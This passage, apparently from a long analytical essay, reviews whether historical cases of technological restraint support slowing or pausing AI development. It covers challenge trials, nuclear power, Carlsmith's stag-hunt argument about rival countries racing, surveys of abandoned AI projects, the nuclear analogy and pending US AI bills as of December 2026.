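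The delay in running challenge studies for Covid-19 was harmful, but it wasn't restraint in Maas's sense, because researchers did eventually run them. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces three major efforts to set them up in 2020 and 2021. The first volunteers received the virus about a year into the pandemic. Scientists had also run at least 60 challenge trials of other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

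These large totals are mostly losses to society, which can be far more than any decision-maker turned down. Pfizer and Moderna, for example, might have earned little extra from having a vaccine two months earlier, because demand wasn't changing that fast. No power company can charge for the lives that cleaner air saves. AI Impacts says it can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. But it adds that some of the gains were private, and that governments are supposed to care about public health.

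Despite that doubt, these three cases are better evidence than most of the longlist, because Heninger says what he thinks each technology was worth and how he estimated it. But they mainly involve outsiders (regulators, voters, review boards and hostile scientists) blocking a project. They are much weaker evidence about whether an actor that stands to profit will hold itself back.

The stricter test also changes how to classify some of Maas's cases. Maas includes Excalibur, a proposed missile defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion, among projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it under other failures to pursue selfish gains, alongside the slow start of nuclear weapons research in the Second World War, rather than as a resisted temptation. However, AI Impacts hadn't investigated Excalibur, and both lists are provisional.

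Grace published a parallel list in December 2022, four months after Maas's essay. It covers technologies that concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed, though she guesses they are valuable. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also points out that many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement. Grace's list overlaps with the AI Impacts studies on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials, so it isn't independent support for them.

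### From "slightly more optimistic" to "doable"

In a summary added to the reposted version of his essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Maas writes that the historical record should make people "slightly more optimistic" about restraint. He adds his usual caveat that this doesn't show restraint on AGI to be desirable, easy or wise.

*Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* quotes the summary as evidence but ends the quotation just before that sentence. It is a list of arguments that someone compiled for a friend in AI safety who doubted that AI progress would stop. "Doable" is a much stronger claim than Maas's. A person could read his essay, raise their estimate of the chance of success from 2% to 4%, and still think an attempt would almost certainly fail. In the comments, a reader called attempts to slow AI significantly "mostly unrealistic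 for the time being". A reply, apparently from the compiler, agreed that slowing it by more than half in the next few years was "highly improbable".

Other campaigners make similar arguments from different examples. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that a pause is "not impossible" because societies draw red lines around technologies all the time. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superhuman AI, points to drugs and American nuclear power, both of which it considers overregulated. These examples show that governments can slow an industry down, sometimes by accident, but not that rival governments would all do so with a technology that each of them wanted.

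Heninger's later essay, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, uses his three cases to answer the fear that only a global police state could enforce a long ban on AI. He argues that existing institutions have already imposed long pauses. One reader objected that historical analogy is "blind to unprecedented change". That is a fair objection to relying on history alone, though Maas doesn't recommend doing so.

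## Whether the conditions for past restraint hold for AI

Maas doesn't expect the lessons of past restraint to apply straightforwardly to AI. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he names three features that seem to have helped actors hold back unilaterally: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, a single institution that owned the work, and public aversion. In 2022 he thought AI lacked these features or had them only weakly. He says AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible, but he doesn't list them.

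### The three conditions in late 2026

Of the conditions for past restraint, the one AI most clearly lacks is a long, unprofitable development period. A nuclear-powered cruise missile is worthless until it is finished, so a government that cancels it halfway gives up no income. AI developers, by contrast, sell each model while they work on the next one. Maas wrote before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

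AI products can have many users without making a profit. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, cite reports that the leading generative models cost far more to maintain than subscriptions bring in, and that only 25% of chief executives see a return on their AI investments. If investors lost patience, the payoff would look distant again and development might slow a lot, though this would be a delay rather than restraint.

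No single institution owns the work either. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a White House deadline for hiring outside auditors. Nvidia mainly sells chips, but the other five are large developers of models, and they compete with DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. No committee could end AI development the way a Soviet committee ended OGAS. The supply chain is more concentrated. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

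Public aversion has probably changed most since Maas wrote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who thought it was too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

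This concern is still weaker than the aversion that closed Italy's nuclear plants. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still use it every day. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of those polled also called promoting innovation highly important. And 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a worried voter has no obvious party to support. Maas's judgement holds up for profits and ownership, but on public opinion it now looks dated, at least for the United States.

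### Levers other than treaties

Maas wants lawyers to look beyond treaties and consider how policymakers see AI, how institutions compete, and where hardware investment goes.

Perceptions have mattered before. For example, faulty intelligence weakened the American case for radiological weapons. Campaigners now want legislators to see AI as more dangerous. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents involving AI agents and asked for binding government safety standards. But the fear of falling behind is also a perception. Ortutay and Sanders report that some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one because China might gain an advantage.

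Rivalry between institutions is harder to use deliberately as a restraint. Infighting delayed India's bomb and, Maas says, the early Soviet force of intercontinental missiles. But it can also have the opposite effect, as in the 1950s, when the US Army and Air Force each built their own intermediate-range missile. A legislature can, however, create an agency whose duties include refusing approval.

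The hardware lever comes from what the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery" in 2020. A research idea can win because it suits existing computers and software, even if a rival idea is better. Training a neural network takes huge numbers of simple multiplications, many of which can run at once. Ordinary processors were poor at this, but graphics chips, developed largely for video games, were good at it. Neural networks took off once researchers started using these chips. Maas thinks neural networks were delayed by symbolic AI, a rival approach that works by explicit rules.

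Maas suggests that lawyers could redirect hardware investment and so entrench a different approach to AI. This would have been much easier before neural networks became dominant. Companies now design chips and whole data centres around them, so current hardware favours the systems that worry people, and a government would have to outspend or restrict a very large industry to change that. Restricting the supply of advanced chips looks more practical than promoting a rival design, because so few companies make them.

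### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh offer some evidence on why organisations drop AI systems. They reviewed academic and other literature and sorted the reasons into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from those affected, development problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. Then they looked for real cases in two places.

One was a public database of AI incidents with 2,109 entries. They searched it for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", read the 143 matches, and kept 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91. But 77 of these systems were already in use, and a database of harms will naturally contain many ethical complaints.

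The other was a survey of people who work on AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned projects, most of which had never reached users, and the reasons were quite different. Development problems contributed to 11 of the 12, organisational dynamics to eight, ethical concerns to three and legal concerns to one. Respondents also described five projects that they thought their organisations should have dropped but didn't.

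Twelve volunteered cases are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern matches Maas's view that genuine concern about risk explains only a few historical cases of restraint. It also suggests that public records overstate the role of ethics, because projects dropped early for mundane reasons rarely make the news.

Abandonment often didn't last, either. Chappidi and Singh excluded many database entries because the system had come back or had only moved. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. In three survey cases, including an attempt to build a language model in-house, the organisation had found outsourcing cheaper or easier. That kind of abandonment may send more business to the leading developers, so the study provides little evidence about whether those developers would ever stop.

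### Whether rivals would race on

Even if one developer or country held back, others might not. Carlsmith argues that the incentives are less hopeless than this suggests. In one example, two countries could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If the rival builds it first, the risk of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two in value.

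If you expect the rival to rush, rushing is also your better option, since winning lowers the risk of extinction and gives you a better world if everyone survives. But if you expect the rival to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Each side may therefore do best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and both mutual racing and mutual slowing are stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

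Whether slowing is stable depends on how much each country dislikes the other's world order. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, its own order at 1, its rival's order at *v*, and a shared order at the midpoint, (1 + *v*)/2. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. With these numbers, rushing is better only if *v* is below 1/9, meaning the country considers a world led by its rival less than a ninth as good as one it leads itself.

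The result is more sensitive to beliefs about risk. A government that thinks rushing carries only a 10% chance of extinction gains no safety by waiting, so it will rush. Carlsmith accepts that an actor who dismisses the danger may race whatever others do, and may not want an agreement. Policymakers' perceptions therefore look like the most important of Maas's levers, because mutual slowing is stable only if both governments take the risk seriously.

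Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country but has several doubts about restraint between countries. Inspectors can look for data centres, but they can't easily find a secret team working on better algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that has paused in a little over two years (about 3.3 halvings). With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. The estimate is uncertain (5 to 14 months per halving), so the first figure could be from about 17 months to almost four years. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI might speed it up by doing the research.

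Ending a pause safely would also be difficult. An international body that approved each new step would need to see how a country's systems worked, and that country would expect the body's staff to leak its secrets to rivals. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he is much less hopeful about decades. A few years could matter a great deal for safety research but would fall well short of restraint in Maas's sense.

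### Concentrated power and lost ground

Even successful restraint could do harm. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing it internationally would concentrate power. Within a country, an aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, while several manufacturers compete. There is no such neutral regulator between countries. Governments might merge their AI work into one project, or one country might use military superiority to stop everyone else. In either case, whoever controlled the enforcement could end up controlling the technology.

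He also worries that democracies would give up a lead to authoritarian states, either by regulating only themselves or by pausing while others caught up. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

These worries apply more to some kinds of restraint than to others. A company that drops out of the AI race on its own concentrates no power, though it falls behind. Unrestrained development can also concentrate power in a company or a government, and a pause might give other institutions time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight between independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. These measures may reduce the danger but also make permanent restraint less likely, so someone who wants Maas's indefinite restraint has to accept more of the risk.

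### Whether a pause would ever end

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, warned that restraint might last too long. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A temporary pause could turn into a long one, as when Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out. If governments demanded proof that a system was safe, developers might not be able to provide it for decades.

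Barnett also argued that a very long pause would require something like a global police state. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving until almost anyone could train a dangerous system, and governments would then have to watch everyone. During the pause, people would miss out on the wealth and medical advances that AI could bring.

Jeffrey Heninger, whose case studies for AI Impacts appeared earlier, replied that the more likely result is dull. The United States went decades without new nuclear plants because regulation made reactors uneconomic, and progress continued elsewhere. Someone told in 1978 that no new plants were coming might have predicted war or economic collapse. He also argued that innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, which rarely move abroad when a government shuts them down, and that algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent left the field.

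Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Heninger's evidence is mostly for pauses of about 50 years, and he admits that there is much less for 1,000. Barnett predicts a police state for pauses longer than a few decades. The open question is how cheap it becomes to build dangerous AI in the meantime. The history of nuclear power can't settle this, because reactors could never be built with ordinary consumer equipment. Barnett's warning also partly supports Maas, because if an indefinite ban is likely enough to worry about, restraint can't be hopeless.

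Delaying superintelligence has drawbacks even if the delay ends on time. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that catastrophes unrelated to AI carry a 0.1% annual risk of ending or permanently crippling civilisation. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight we give future generations. He thinks a pause could easily achieve this for at least a few years. His view assumes the pause works perfectly, so it is closer to a best case than a forecast.

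### What the nuclear comparison can support

Much of Maas's best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which critics say are too different from AI to teach much. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Several differences recur in these works: AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about AI's risks in a way they didn't about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

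Hatz replies that the comparison has three uses that don't depend on close similarity:

- **It supplies concepts.** For example, some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction to a world in which rival states could sabotage each other's AI projects.
- **It warns of mistakes.** The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A proposal that froze the American lead in AI might fail for the same reason.
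- **It makes ambitious ideas respectable.** Governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so similar proposals for AI needn't sound absurd.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but not of Maas's outside-view argument. Past cases should raise our estimate of the chance that restraint on AI would work only if they resemble AI in the ways that affect success. Concepts and warnings from nuclear history can be useful without changing that estimate, and some of the warnings should lower it. The nuclear record therefore supports Maas's call for research better than it supports his slight optimism.

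### Restraint in Maas's portfolio and in Congress

Restraint is a small part of Maas's own strategy. His *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* sets out 15 approaches, including "Containing", which means coordinating so that AGI is "delayed or never built". In a comment on it, Maas says he weakly favours a portfolio of six others, including exploratory research, technical safety work and flexible institutions. He would switch to Containing if alignment looked extremely unlikely to succeed. He is wary of drastic steps that are hard to reverse when so much is uncertain.

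That is consistent with calling restraint a backup, but a backup takes time to prepare. A government that waited until alignment looked hopeless might have no way to monitor chips and no agreement to build on. Carlsmith's case for "building the brakes" early avoids this problem, since governments can prepare to stop without deciding to stop. Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, is compatible with such preparation. It lists technological restraint among the historical lessons worth studying and includes temporary and permanent pauses among policy proposals, without endorsing either.

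Some American legislators now want a degree of restraint on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards restricting development itself, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

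None of these three proposals would impose restraint in Maas's sense, since a developer could fix a blocked model and apply again, and they would bind only developers within US jurisdiction. They are also unlikely to pass quickly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three proposals was law, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.
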